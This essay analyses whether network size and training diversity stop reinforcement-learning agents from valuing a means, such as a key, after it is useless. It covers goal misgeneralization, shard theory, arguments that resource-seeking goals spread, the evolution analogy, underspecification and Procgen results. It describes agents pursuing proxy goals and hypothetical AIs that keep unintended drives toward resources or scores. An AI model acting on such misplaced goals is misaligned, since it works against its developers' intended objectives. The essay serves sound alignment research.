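# Whether larger networks and more diverse data keep learned value confined to its proper contexts

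## How the value of a means can spread, and what would hold it in place

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over the long run. Reward often comes late. A chess program may earn nothing until the game is over, and by then it has made forty moves, some good and some bad. Because of this delay, many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow from a given situation.

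An agent might play a maze game with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest earns a reward of 1 and uses up a key, while picking up a key earns nothing. Temporal-difference learning, a common training method, trains a value function to estimate future reward. It moves the estimate for each situation towards the reward that came next plus the estimate for the situation after it. The estimate rises first for standing at a chest with a key, since the reward follows immediately, then for the corridor leading to the chest, and eventually for picking up the key. After enough play, the value function assigns a high value to holding a key.

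So far, the agent is right to value the key. The key has instrumental value, worth as a means to reward, while opening the chest has terminal value, worth as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) draws the same distinction between goals and warns that even slightly mixing the two in a reward function can do severe damage. A value function doesn't record this distinction, because it assigns a single number to each situation, whether that situation is good as a means or as an end. Yet the key's value should disappear once the agent has opened the last chest. If the estimate stays high after that, the agent is in effect treating a means as an end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes game agents that did much the same when they kept collecting keys they could not use. Whether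 a bigger network and more varied training would make the key's estimated value depend on there being chests left to open is an open question, and the answer depends on how value spreads.

### One set of weights for many situations

Agents use function approximation, in which a single formula, usually a neural network, computes the value estimate for every situation from one shared set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Adjusting the weights after one experience changes the estimates for other situations too. This is how a key's value, learned in one maze, carries over to a new maze, and it can also carry over this way to a maze with no chests left. A table with a separate entry for every situation would prevent value from spreading by accident, but it would be impossibly large and useless in a maze the agent had never seen.

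Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure this spreading as interference. The gradient for each situation lists how much the estimate would change if each weight changed a little, and interference is the inner product of the gradients for two situations. When it is large and positive, raising the estimate in one situation also raises it in the other, and when it is zero, the other estimate doesn't change. Some interference is needed because, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out, a network with none between situations cannot extrapolate at all. A well-behaved key-collector needs strong interference among situations where a chest remains, and little between those and situations where none does.

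Whether a network values a key only while there is a chest to unlock depends on its features, the internal signals from which it computes its estimate. "Key held" is a context-free feature, active whether or not there is anything to unlock. "Key held and chest still closed" is a context-gated feature, active only while the key has a use. A weighted sum of a key signal and a chest signal cannot reproduce the context-gated feature, because it adds the same amount for the key whether or not the chest is closed. An ordinary neural network can reproduce it using its most common building block, the rectified linear unit, which outputs its summed input when that is positive and zero otherwise. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) rewrites this as a linear response multiplied by an on-off gate. A unit that adds 1 for a held key, adds 1 for a closed chest and subtracts 1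 gives a positive output only when the key is held and the chest is closed.

Capacity means how rich a set of functions a network can represent. Researchers usually vary it by changing the network's width (the number of units in each layer) or its number of parameters. A network large enough to fit every training example exactly is overparameterized. Training diversity means how many different situations training contains, and in which respects they differ. The kind of difference matters as well as the number of situations. If ten thousand mazes have very different walls but all have more chests than keys, they provide no information about a key with nothing to open. Langosco and colleagues trained on a great variety of procedurally generated levels (built by a program) and still concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

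Such levels can lack distinguishing cases, which are training situations where pursuing a proxy goal earns less than pursuing the intended one. "Collect keys" is a proxy for "open chests" because it calls for nearly the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Without enough distinguishing cases, an agent may show goal misgeneralization. As Langosco and colleagues define it, the agent still acts capably in a changed environment but scores badly because it appears to optimize a different reward. For this to happen, they say, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must closely match the intended goal in training but differ from it later. These conditions don't guarantee the failure, which in their account also depends on the learner's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally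 well.

### The key and the chest in numbers

We can work out one such leaning by hand. Suppose the agent holds a key, and c is 1 if a chest remains and 0 if none does. The key's true value then equals c. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Gradient descent trains it by repeatedly nudging the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error.

Suppose first that the model has only the feature "key", with a single weight w, and that 1% of training cases have c = 0. The average squared error is 0.99(1 − w)² + 0.01w², which is smallest at w = 0.99. The model therefore estimates the key's value as 0.99 everywhere, including where the key is useless. Longer training would not change this, even though the training data include both situations, because the model lacks the capacity to separate them. More varied data would not be enough either. If half the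 cases had c = 0, the estimate would be 0.5 everywhere, which is still too high where the key is useless and now much too low where it is useful.

Suppose the model has a second feature, "key and chest", with its own weight. Weights of 0 on "key" and 1 on "key and chest" would give the right value with or without a chest. But if every training case has c = 1, both features are always active, so the estimate is the sum of the two weights, and any pair that adds up to 1 fits the data exactly. Because the features are equally active, gradient descent from zero adds the same amount to both weights at every step and stops at 0.5 each. When no chests are left, only "key" is active, and the model values a useless key at 0.5 despite having zero training error.

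The equal split is an instance of a general result. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that when a linear regression has many perfect solutions, gradient descent ends at the one nearest to its starting weights. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) states a matching theorem that, for problems with more weights than examples, gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest norm if the step size is small enough and the starting weights are suitable, such as all zeros. Among pairs of weights that add up to 1, the equal pair has the smallest norm.

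So the starting point matters. If earlier training had already put a weight of 1 on "key" and 0 on "key and chest", those weights would already fit the new data, so training wouldn't change them and the useless key would keep its full value of 1. If the weights were reversed, the useless key would be worth 0. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in trained agents. They taught agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in small mazes, retrained copies on a second object, and then offered 108 agents a choice between two objects in 276 different pairings. Preferences for the first object's features persisted after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents put much less value on the second object's other feature than they otherwise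 would have. A model with a few weight-like variables, each following the reward gradient, predicted the choices well. Brown and Young describe the model's movement as repeated projection onto hyperplanes, which is similar to how training in the key example moves the weights to the nearest point on a line. The experiment supports this mechanism but not the particular figure of 0.5, because colours and shapes are not conditions on a means, and the experiment recorded where agents went rather than their value estimates.

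Capacity enters the example through the number of features. Give the model u copies of the context-free feature and g copies of the gated one, and again train only at c = 1 from zero. All the copies are active together, so each ends up with a weight of 1/(u + g). On a useless key only the u context-free copies stay active, and the value left over is

u / (u + g).

With one copy of each, this fraction is the 0.5 from before. With one context-free copy and nine gated ones it is 0.1, and with nine context-free copies and one gated one it is 0.9. Doubling both kinds leaves it unchanged, so the effect of a larger network depends on which features the extra capacity adds. The definition of interference gives the same fraction. It divides the inner product of the gradients for the useful and useless keys by the inner product of the useful key's gradient with itself.

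In real networks, features differ in strength, and hidden layers change their features as they learn. Strength matters as well as number, since doubling a feature's output has the same effect as having four copies of it. The formula is therefore a guide to what to look for inside a network, not a way to make forecasts.

### When training includes the useless key

So far, the two-feature model's training data has contained no useless keys. Now suppose that c = 0 in a share a of the cases. Only the correct pair of weights fits every case, and gradient descent will reach it, but that takes a long time.

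The speed depends on a 2×2 matrix that records how often the features are active together. "Key" is always active, which gives the 1 in the top left corner. "Key and chest" is active in a share 1 − a of the cases, which gives the other three entries:

```
C  =  |   1      1 − a  |
      | 1 − a    1 − a  |
```

Such a matrix has two perpendicular directions that it merely stretches, and the stretching factors are its eigenvalues. Here they are

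½ [(2 − a) ± √(4 − 8a + 5a²)],

or roughly 2 and a/2 when a is small. An appendix to *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) derives what this means for training: at each update, the error along a direction shrinks by the factor 1 minus the step size times that direction's eigenvalue. In the fast direction both weights rise together, and this is the main fit, which makes useful keys worth 1. In the slow direction weight moves from "key" to "key and chest" while the sum stays about the same. That is the correction. At a = 0.01 the eigenvalues are 1.985 and 0.00499, so the correction runs about 400 times slower than the main fit. With a step size of 0.1, and each update averaged over all the cases, the estimates develop as follows.

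| Updates | Value of a useful key | Value of a useless key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

The useless key gains value at first as a side effect of the main fit. By the hundredth update, the average squared error has fallen by more than 99.7%, and a developer watching that figure could reasonably stop training then, even though the useless key still has almost half the value. Increasing the step size helps little, because steps much above 1 make the fast direction overshoot and diverge. Showing the rare case more often works better. The ratio of the two speeds drops from about 400 to 38 when a tenth of the cases have c = 0, and to 7 when half of them do.

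Some features of real training probably slow the correction further. The calculation assumed that training compares each estimate with the reward that actually follows. Temporal-difference learning compares it with the next estimate, and after the last chest is open, the next situation also contains a useless key, overvalued by the same amount. If the agent discounts future reward by 1% per step, the comparison reveals only a hundredth of the error. A full-sized correction comes only at the end of the episode, where no future reward remains. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) studied a related problem they called leakage propagation: where the true value jumps sharply, these updates spread the network's approximation errors further. They demonstrated this in experiments and proved that it must occur in a simple chain of states.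 The key's value jumps in this way when the last chest is opened, falling from 1 to 0.

Training may also stop changing the network before it has learned the condition. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In one test, the experimenters brightened all the dog pictures in a data set and darkened all the cat pictures. The network classified the altered pictures perfectly and failed on the originals, having learned only the brightness. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) traces the effect to the error signal, because once one feature classifies an example correctly, that example contributes little to learning any other. Its simplest demonstration uses a network with 500 hidden units and two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network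 learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network ignored one coordinate almost entirely. Neither longer training nor a different optimizer changed this. With 500 units for a two-dimensional problem, capacity was hardly the obstacle. These are classifiers with a different error measure, so the theorems do not transfer directly to value estimates, but the two-feature model gets stuck at 0.5 for the same basic reason, which is that its examples already fit and no signal remains to move the weight.

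However, Bengio and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning tends towards low interference and generalizes too little, the reverse of what they saw in supervised learning. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* likewise reports that value-based agents update their estimates almost as if they were filling in a lookup table. In networks like that, a useless key might pick up far less than half the value of a useful one, but the same narrowness would keep the value of a useful key from reaching new mazes. The thesis also found broader effects from one state to another in networks trained by policy gradients, which adjust the agent's choice of actions directly, so an agent could still chase keys even if its value function were fairly well confined.

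### Three separate questions

To keep the value in its proper context, the network must first be able to represent the condition. The one-feature model cannot, so some error remains however long it trains. Extra capacity helps if it supplies a gated feature and the agent's observations include the chest. If the agent has no memory and cannot see the chest, no network width is enough.

The training data may still not reveal the condition. When every training case had c = 1, the two-feature model had no error left even though half the value was assigned to the wrong feature, so its training record would not show the mistake. More mazes of the same kind would not change this. Correcting the estimate in training, or exposing it in testing, requires a case that distinguishes the two features.

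Even when the network can represent the condition and the data are sufficient to teach it, training may end before the network learns it, because the remaining error is very small and shrinks slowly. More updates help, and so does a larger share of distinguishing cases. Extra width could help or hurt. Saxe and colleagues found that, in the gated networks they analysed, connections that serve many pathways learn faster than connections that serve few. A context-free key signal might likewise be learned faster than a gated one, because it is active in more situations.

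Experiments on network size and data variety often change the answer to more than one of these questions at once. If a researcher widens the network while every training maze still has enough chests for all its keys, the result can show only which features the extra width favours. If the training mazes include useless keys, a wider network might do better because it can represent the condition or because it learns the condition sooner, and the researcher can't tell which from a single score at the end of training.

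## Three views of what size and variety do

Opinions differ on whether a bigger network and more varied training would stop an agent valuing a key it can no longer use. On the confinement view, both would help, because a large network has the capacity to learn when the key matters, and varied training penalizes estimates that ignore this. On the spreading view, agents tend to value a means outside its proper context anyway, and a more capable agent just pursues the wrong thing more effectively. On the distinguishing-cases view, neither size nor variety determines much by itself, and the outcome depends on whether training includes situations where valuing the key when it is useless reduces reward. Most people who argue for these views were writing about the goals of AI systems in general, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a value function.

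### Room for conditions

The case for confinement starts from the limits of small networks. A network with few features has to use each of them in many situations, and it cannot learn every exception. Suppose it has room for a few conditions, such as "chest still closed", and training picks the ones that reduce the error most. If the true value is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it fails, and the condition fails in a fraction a of cases, then ignoring it leaves an average squared error of a(1 − a). That is 0.16 for a condition that fails a fifth of the time and 0.0099 for one that fails 1% of the time. A network with room for only one condition will learn the common exception and miss the rare one, while a wider network can learn both. Real networks don't choose features from a list, but this example shows why they might use extra width to represent conditions.

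Varied training could help by making exceptions more common. If useless keys rise from 1% of cases to 10%, the error from ignoring them grows ninefold, to 0.09. This can happen without anyone planning it. If a level generator draws the number of keys and the number of chests independently, each from one to ten, keys will outnumber chests in 45% of levels. But if the generator always places at least as many chests as keys, no keys are useless, so a is 0 and even a huge network gains nothing by learning the condition.

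A defender of confinement could still argue that mazes differing only in their walls and colours might help. To open chests in all of them, the network needs a chest signal that works everywhere, and the context-gated feature uses such a signal. This variety would therefore raise g in the formula u/(u + g). But it might also raise u, since the network needs a key signal that works everywhere too, and I see no way to tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger.

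In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind come closest to stating the claim about scale. They treat the pursuit of a wrong goal as one kind of robustness failure, and they write that larger models, more data or more computing power can often reduce such failures. They also recommend more varied training data, as Langosco and colleagues had done. But they list the effect of scale on goal misgeneralization as a question for future study, so their remark about size is an expectation based on other robustness problems.

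Shard theory seems to offer more direct support, since it makes context central to what a value is. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, created by reinforcement events. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Shard theorists expect something similar in artificial networks, where a computation that led to reward becomes more likely to run again in similar situations.

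In this theory, a shard is therefore active in situations similar to those in which reward came. A room with a key and no chest may look very much like the rooms where picking up a key led to reward, and if so, the key shard would be active there too. The theory does not imply that the shard becomes inactive where the key stops being useful, or that a larger network would place this boundary more accurately. One reader, commenting on *Shard theory is it true for humans*, accepted the theory for very basic reinforcement learners but wondered whether larger systems running for longer would develop higher-level goals. If they did, size might make values less dependent on context.

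Pope made a separate claim about scale in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said that developers can usually reproduce a desired behaviour "given sufficient scale and sufficient training and sufficient resources", provided they can express it in a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. He was more worried about the aspects of human values that nobody knows to include. In the key example, his claim supports confinement if useless keys affect the training loss, but otherwise it doesn't apply.

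In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, the character Simplicia argues that training can shape what a system ends up pursuing, because people constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. This is a fair point about many systems. In the key game, though, "train for opening chests" and "train for collecting keys" can describe the same training run, and we can't tell from past successes which of the two we would get.

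A network may also learn the wrong condition. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, discusses a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. It seems to have learned to head for the top right corner, and to go for the cheese only once it was there. Shard theorists rightly count this as evidence for goals that switch with context, but the switch depends on where the cheese was during training. Kokotajlo and two colleagues also estimated how likely different kinds of goals were to play a prominent part in an advanced AI in their scenario. They gave 80% to 90% to goals that change with the circumstances and 50% to 80% to proxies or generally useful means, so they evidently think an AI could have both.

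### Why value might spread anyway

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give the fullest argument that learned value spreads beyond its proper contexts. They start from the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes with reward. They grant that training on a wider range of tasks would break many accidental links between reward and features of the environment. But some links would survive because they aren't accidental. Many real tasks require resources, so training on many tasks could keep reinforcing the acquisition of resources.

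If that is right, more variety could even make things worse, and a variant of the two-feature model shows how. Training consists of T equally common tasks, and resources are worth 1 in all of them. The model has one context-free feature, "resources held", and for each task a gated feature, "resources held and this task unfinished". In every training case the context-free feature is active together with one of the gated ones. Gradient descent from zero therefore moves the context-free weight T times as fast as any gated weight, and the context-free weight ends at

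T / (T + 1).

The value the model assigns to resources when no task is left rises with the number of tasks, from 0.5 with one task to 0.9 with nine and 0.99 with 99. Each new task has its own condition, and the only thing the tasks share is that resources help. The result depends on the features available, since adding one general feature, "resources held and some task unfinished", brings the value below 0.5 however many tasks there are. The argument is also weaker for keys, which are useful in far fewer tasks than money or time.

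Ngo and colleagues also suggest that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions if networks can represent them more simply. They compare "follow instructions" with "follow instructions in English"; "hold keys" and "hold keys while a chest is closed" differ in the same way. Experiments are needed to test whether training has this simplicity bias. As an example of a broad goal, Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a language model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. That spread was welcome, but cases like it give the spreading view some support, because developers want networks to reuse broad features in new situations, and features that transfer skills can also transfer misplaced values.

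Kokotajlo imagines an AI that first trains on thousands of video games, many of which display a score, and later learns to do office work. It might keep some drive to make such numbers go up, in which case a developer who added a shiny score counter to its workspace would distract it from its job. He acknowledges that pursuing the intended goal would also earn high reward in training, so the AI might learn that goal instead. He answers that the learner's inductive biases determine which goal it learns, and that predicting which concepts a network will easily learn as goals is "more an art than a science". He adds that generally useful means, such as resources, are a small, specific subset of the proxies an AI might learn. The spreading view requires inductive biases that favor those means, and this argument alone doesn't show that they do.

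Richard Ngo has also argued that the line between means and ends was never as firm as people suppose. He compares values to genes. One could call a plant's chlorophyll genes terminal and its other genes means of passing them on, and this would even predict a good deal about how plants evolve. But the chlorophyll genes are special only because they came early and many later genes depend on them, so replacing them would break too much. Ngo thinks human values grow in a similar way. People start with a few early values and develop strategies for satisfying them, and those strategies become values that call for further strategies.

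Critics replied that many human means never become ends. Plenty of people work for years at jobs they never grow to love, and people also come to love things after trying them once, without ever having used them as a means. A related reply compares goals to staff in an organization, since a subgoal that stops helping is usually dropped, though a few persist. Another reply is that pursuing something as a means depends on believing that it works. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop on learning that it isn't healthy, but liking the taste doesn't depend on that belief.

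These replies show that hardening is not a general law, and the spinach case suggests where to expect it. A desire that depends on a belief about results can disappear as soon as the belief changes. Likewise, an agent that plans with a model of the maze could work out that no chests are left and ignore the key. A value function, however, stores the result of past learning, and its estimate changes only if its features reflect the missing chest or further training corrects it. The human evidence is therefore more reassuring about agents that plan than about agents that act on stored estimates.

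Planning helps only if the agent is planning for the right thing. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions would make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if the scoring part gives keys a high score for their own sake, better predictions also make the agent better at collecting useless keys. This is why they say that greater capability or scale "does not guarantee aligned goals". A system may well understand what its developers wanted, but that understanding doesn't by itself change what training selects for, which is low error and whatever the learner's biases favour. This argument is about the effects of misplaced value once it exists, and gives no reason to think that a larger network misplaces more of it.

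*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that some demonstrations of the problem rely on very obvious and crude differences between training and testing, so they reveal little about more realistic settings. It adds that the examples show only behaviour, so they cannot prove that a system has learned a particular goal. For example, an agent that picks up useless keys may value them highly, or it may have a habit of picking things up.

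### The analogy with evolution

Writers on this subject often cite human evolution as a large-scale example of spreading. Natural selection favoured whatever increased the number of descendants, and humans came to want things that used to accompany having more of them. Ngo and colleagues give social approval as an example. A more familiar one is sex, which people still want when they use contraception, much as an agent might still want keys after every chest is open. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the break with reproductive fitness came late, with a burst of technology that included contraception, rather than straight after the invention of farming. If he is right, a value can seem confined to its proper contexts for a very long time before new circumstances show that it isn't. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* quotes him and calls this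 common story about sex and contraception misleading.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the whole comparison. He says evolution slowly changes the genome, which sets up the brain's reward system, and each brain then learns from scratch. At two updates a second over twenty years, a single brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes. On this account, our ancestors and modern people are separate training runs in different environments, rather than one agent trained on the savannah and then deployed in a city. The example therefore can't show what happens to a value learned in one setting when the agent moves to another, which is what we want to know about the key.

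There are other objections to the analogy with evolution. According to *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training data and the reward for each action, so they can deliberately include a useless key in training. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* denies that evolution failed, because human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's own measure. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope recommends looking at how people learn within their lifetimes, which researchers can observe and experiment on today.

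Pope's objection seems to me largely right about what the analogy can prove.

This point removes the most dramatic example of the spreading view but does not refute it, because people also form habits within a lifetime that outlast their use. Even someone who accepts the analogy would learn little from it about size and variety, since evolution provides no comparison between larger and smaller brains, or between varied and uniform upbringings, with everything else equal.

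### Many networks that fit equally well

The distinguishing-cases view rests on the simpler observation that training data often fail to single out one solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on fresh data of the same kind. Arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, then determine which one the developer gets. The two-feature model trained only on cases with a chest is a small example, because its data did not determine the value of a useless key.

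Epidemics provide an example with real consequences. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease, and D is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows according to

dI/dt = (β − 1/D) I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 1.1 with D = 1 fit the counts. But the first pair gives a peak with about 15% of the population infected, and the second only about 0.4%. More early counts would hardly help, even if they came from many towns. A few counts from when the epidemic starts to slow would help much more. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their starting value of D, just as the value of a useless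 key depended on the starting weights.

On this account a larger network can add to the difficulty. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a model with more parameters than data points is always underspecified. They analysed wide networks with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and fixed and only the second layer is trained. Two such networks with different random weights have practically the same error on ordinary test data. Yet for either network, one can construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. The result shows that networks with equal test scores can have very different weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often ordinary changes would hurt, because the shift is designed to cause errors.

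In a genetic example that involves no such tailoring, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. All of them did about equally well on British participants, but their accuracy varied much more on non-British participants. A predictor's accuracy on the first group was a poor guide to its accuracy on the second, with a rank correlation of only 0.135. These predictors are not value functions, but the argument requires only a score that can be achieved in several ways.

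D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which relying on a misleading cue is the best way to score well in training. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that the picture of the skin might not contain, so the best-scoring classifier had to use them. With underspecification, a good solution is among the best-scoring ones, but training may return a bad one that scores equally well. Underspecification is the more hopeful diagnosis for the key game, because a developer can rule out the bad solutions by adding cases on which they score worse.

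Shah and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which training does not separate a means from its end. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI learns to schedule Alice's social life, and Alice usually meets her friends at restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" then call for the same actions. Adding more friends, cuisines and cities would make the data more varied without separating the two goals, whereas a single season in which Alice wanted video calls would separate them. Shah and colleagues also stress that such cases are hard to think of beforehand, because so many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, from peace between major powers to cheap clean water.

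Their work also shows that distinguishing cases are a matter of degree. In one game, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters, so a shield is worth having only while monsters remain. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, still gathered too many shields once the monsters were gone, though fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved correctly. The short episodes did contain some relevant information, since the agents sometimes collected apples for reward and were never rewarded for a shield, but this was evidently too little.

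*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes the role of variety less precisely. In its account, goal misgeneralization requires either training that is not diverse enough or a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. On the distinguishing-cases view, these are hardly alternatives, because a lack of diversity matters only by letting the proxy correlate with the goal.

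The view is too strong, however, if it means that size has no effect unless the training data include cases that distinguish the possible solutions. When several solutions fit, the learner's biases choose among them, and width may change those biases. Under the formula u/(u + g), a wider network that gained mostly gated features would value a useless key less, even if it had never met one. Underspecification implies only that nobody can rely on this. It also suggests a test: train many copies of the network from different random starts. If the copies disagree about useless keys, the data don't determine how to value them, whereas full agreement means that some bias does, whether or not the result is correct. Shah and colleagues suggest having a system defer to humans whenever the solutions that fit its training data conflict, although they warn that a system that demands unanimity may be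 too cautious to be useful.

### What each view predicts

On all three views, adding useless keys to training will help a network value keys only where they are useful. The views differ on how much a wide network adds to this benefit, and on whether the benefit extends to other means that training never showed to be useless. Irrelevant variety, such as new walls and colours in mazes that always have enough chests, is a sharper test because the views' predictions differ in direction. The table gives each view in its strong form.

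| Change in training | Confinement view | Spreading view | Distinguishing-cases view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, same data | Useless keys lose value as the network gains room for conditions | Useless keys keep their value, and the agent collects them more skilfully | No dependable change without useless keys in the data; with them, width helps until the network can represent the condition |
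| More irrelevant variety | Some loss of value, as the network learns a more general chest signal | No loss, and possibly a gain for means that are useful in every new setting | Better skills, but no dependable change in the value of a useless key |
| More distinguishing cases | A large loss of value, especially in wide networks | A loss for the means and conditions that training covers, while others go on leaking | A large loss at any width that can represent the condition |

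## What the Procgen experiments show about training levels and network width

Researchers have varied both the number of training levels and the width of the network on a large scale, though to study scores rather than misplaced value. Much of this work uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level's layout, backgrounds and object positions from a random seed. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and picks one of 15 actions. Since the program can generate almost any number of levels, researchers can train an agent on a fixed set and test it on levels it has never seen. The generalization gap is the difference between the agent's training and test scores.

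One of the games, Heist, closely resembles the key example. The agent moves through a maze towards a gem behind coloured locks, each of which needs a key of the same colour. Only the gem earns reward, so the keys are useful only for reaching it.

### How many levels it takes

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps each on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains a value function alongside a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did far better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

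In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the training levels. Classifiers usually do worse on their training data as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which some levels teach skills that help with others. They also trained agents on a single hard level in each of eight games, including Heist, and those agents had earned no reward after 200 million steps. In Heist, an agent that never reaches the gem has no reward to trace back to the keys, so some variety in levels may be necessary before a key acquires any value.

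Another experiment used the same levels in the same order in every episode. The agent started on the first level and advanced each time it completed one, until it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the experimenters then chose the sequence at random, scores fell sharply. The agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though their training scores had risen steadily.

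A 2020 competition gives an idea of how much a shortage of levels lowers scores, even when people work hard to overcome it (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). The finalists' agents trained for 8 million steps on each of 20 games, either on 200 levels per game or on as many as the generator produced, and then played 1,000 random levels. A score of 0 is roughly what an agent can get without seeing the screen, and 1 is close to the best possible. The winning team scored 0.608 with 200 levels and 0.768 without the limit. The team that came second without the limit, at 0.734, came eighth with 200 levels, at 0.445. Teams could enter different programs for the two conditions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the learning method evidently affects how much an agent gets out of 200 levels.

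### What width added

For the width experiment, Cobbe and colleagues used the IMPALA network, a 15-layer image network. Each layer consists of channels, each of which responds to one learned pattern wherever it appears in the picture. The researchers multiplied the number of channels by 1, 2 and 4 and reduced the learning rate to match. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of channels. They also trained the Nature-CNN, a small three-layer network used in earlier work on Atari games.

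The wider networks learned faster when every level was available, and after training on 500 levels they also scored higher on unseen ones. The Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. The gains varied by game, but the overall result contradicts the worry that a larger network will memorize more of its training set and do worse elsewhere.

This gives the confinement view some support. A network has to recognize keys, locks and walls before it can learn any condition that involves them, and the smallest network apparently couldn't recognize them.

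### Unseen levels from the same generator

The test levels in all these experiments come from the same generator as the training levels, so a proxy goal that works in training will usually work in the test as well. Heist, for example, generates solvable levels in which the agent needs keys to reach the gem. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would pick them up, open the locks and take the gem, much like an agent that wanted only the gem. Its score on 10,000 new levels would not reveal the difference. Langosco and colleagues had to modify Procgen games to expose the wrong goals.

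Even if the generator occasionally produced a useless key, chasing it would barely change the agent's average score. Suppose that 1% of levels contain a useless key, that chasing it loses the whole reward, and that the agent always chases it. If the agent scores 0.90 on the other levels, its average is 0.891, a drop small enough that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide it. In many levels the mistake would lower the score even less, because the agent could collect the useless key and then finish as usual.

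Higher scores on unseen levels show that skills transfer, but they don't measure whether learned value stays confined to its proper contexts. Widening the network could improve skills while raising, lowering or not changing the value it assigns to a useless key.

### Why value estimates need to know the level

Value estimates can also generalize differently from the policy trained alongside them. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) explain why in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the player jumps between ledges and collects a mushroom for a reward of 10. The opening screens contain the same objects in the same places and differ only in colours and background patterns. The correct action in both is to move right. But a trained agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. If the agent discounts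 future reward by 1% per step, the first opening is worth about 7.9 and the second about 6.1.

No relevant feature of the opening screen shows how long the level is. A value function can still predict the value of both levels correctly by memorizing that the one with the black background is short and the one with the blue background is long, but this doesn't help on any other level. If it ignores the background, its best estimate for both levels is their average value, about 7.0, and its squared error stays at about 0.8 however long it trains.

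Raileanu and Fergus's experiments fit this account. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents trained on more levels scored better on unseen ones but ended training with larger value errors. In a single Ninja level, the value estimated after training on 200 levels rose almost linearly towards the end, as if it tracked the number of steps remaining. With 10,000 training levels, this pattern disappeared. Seen this way, the larger error is partly a good sign, because it comes from no longer memorizing facts that would not carry over to new levels.

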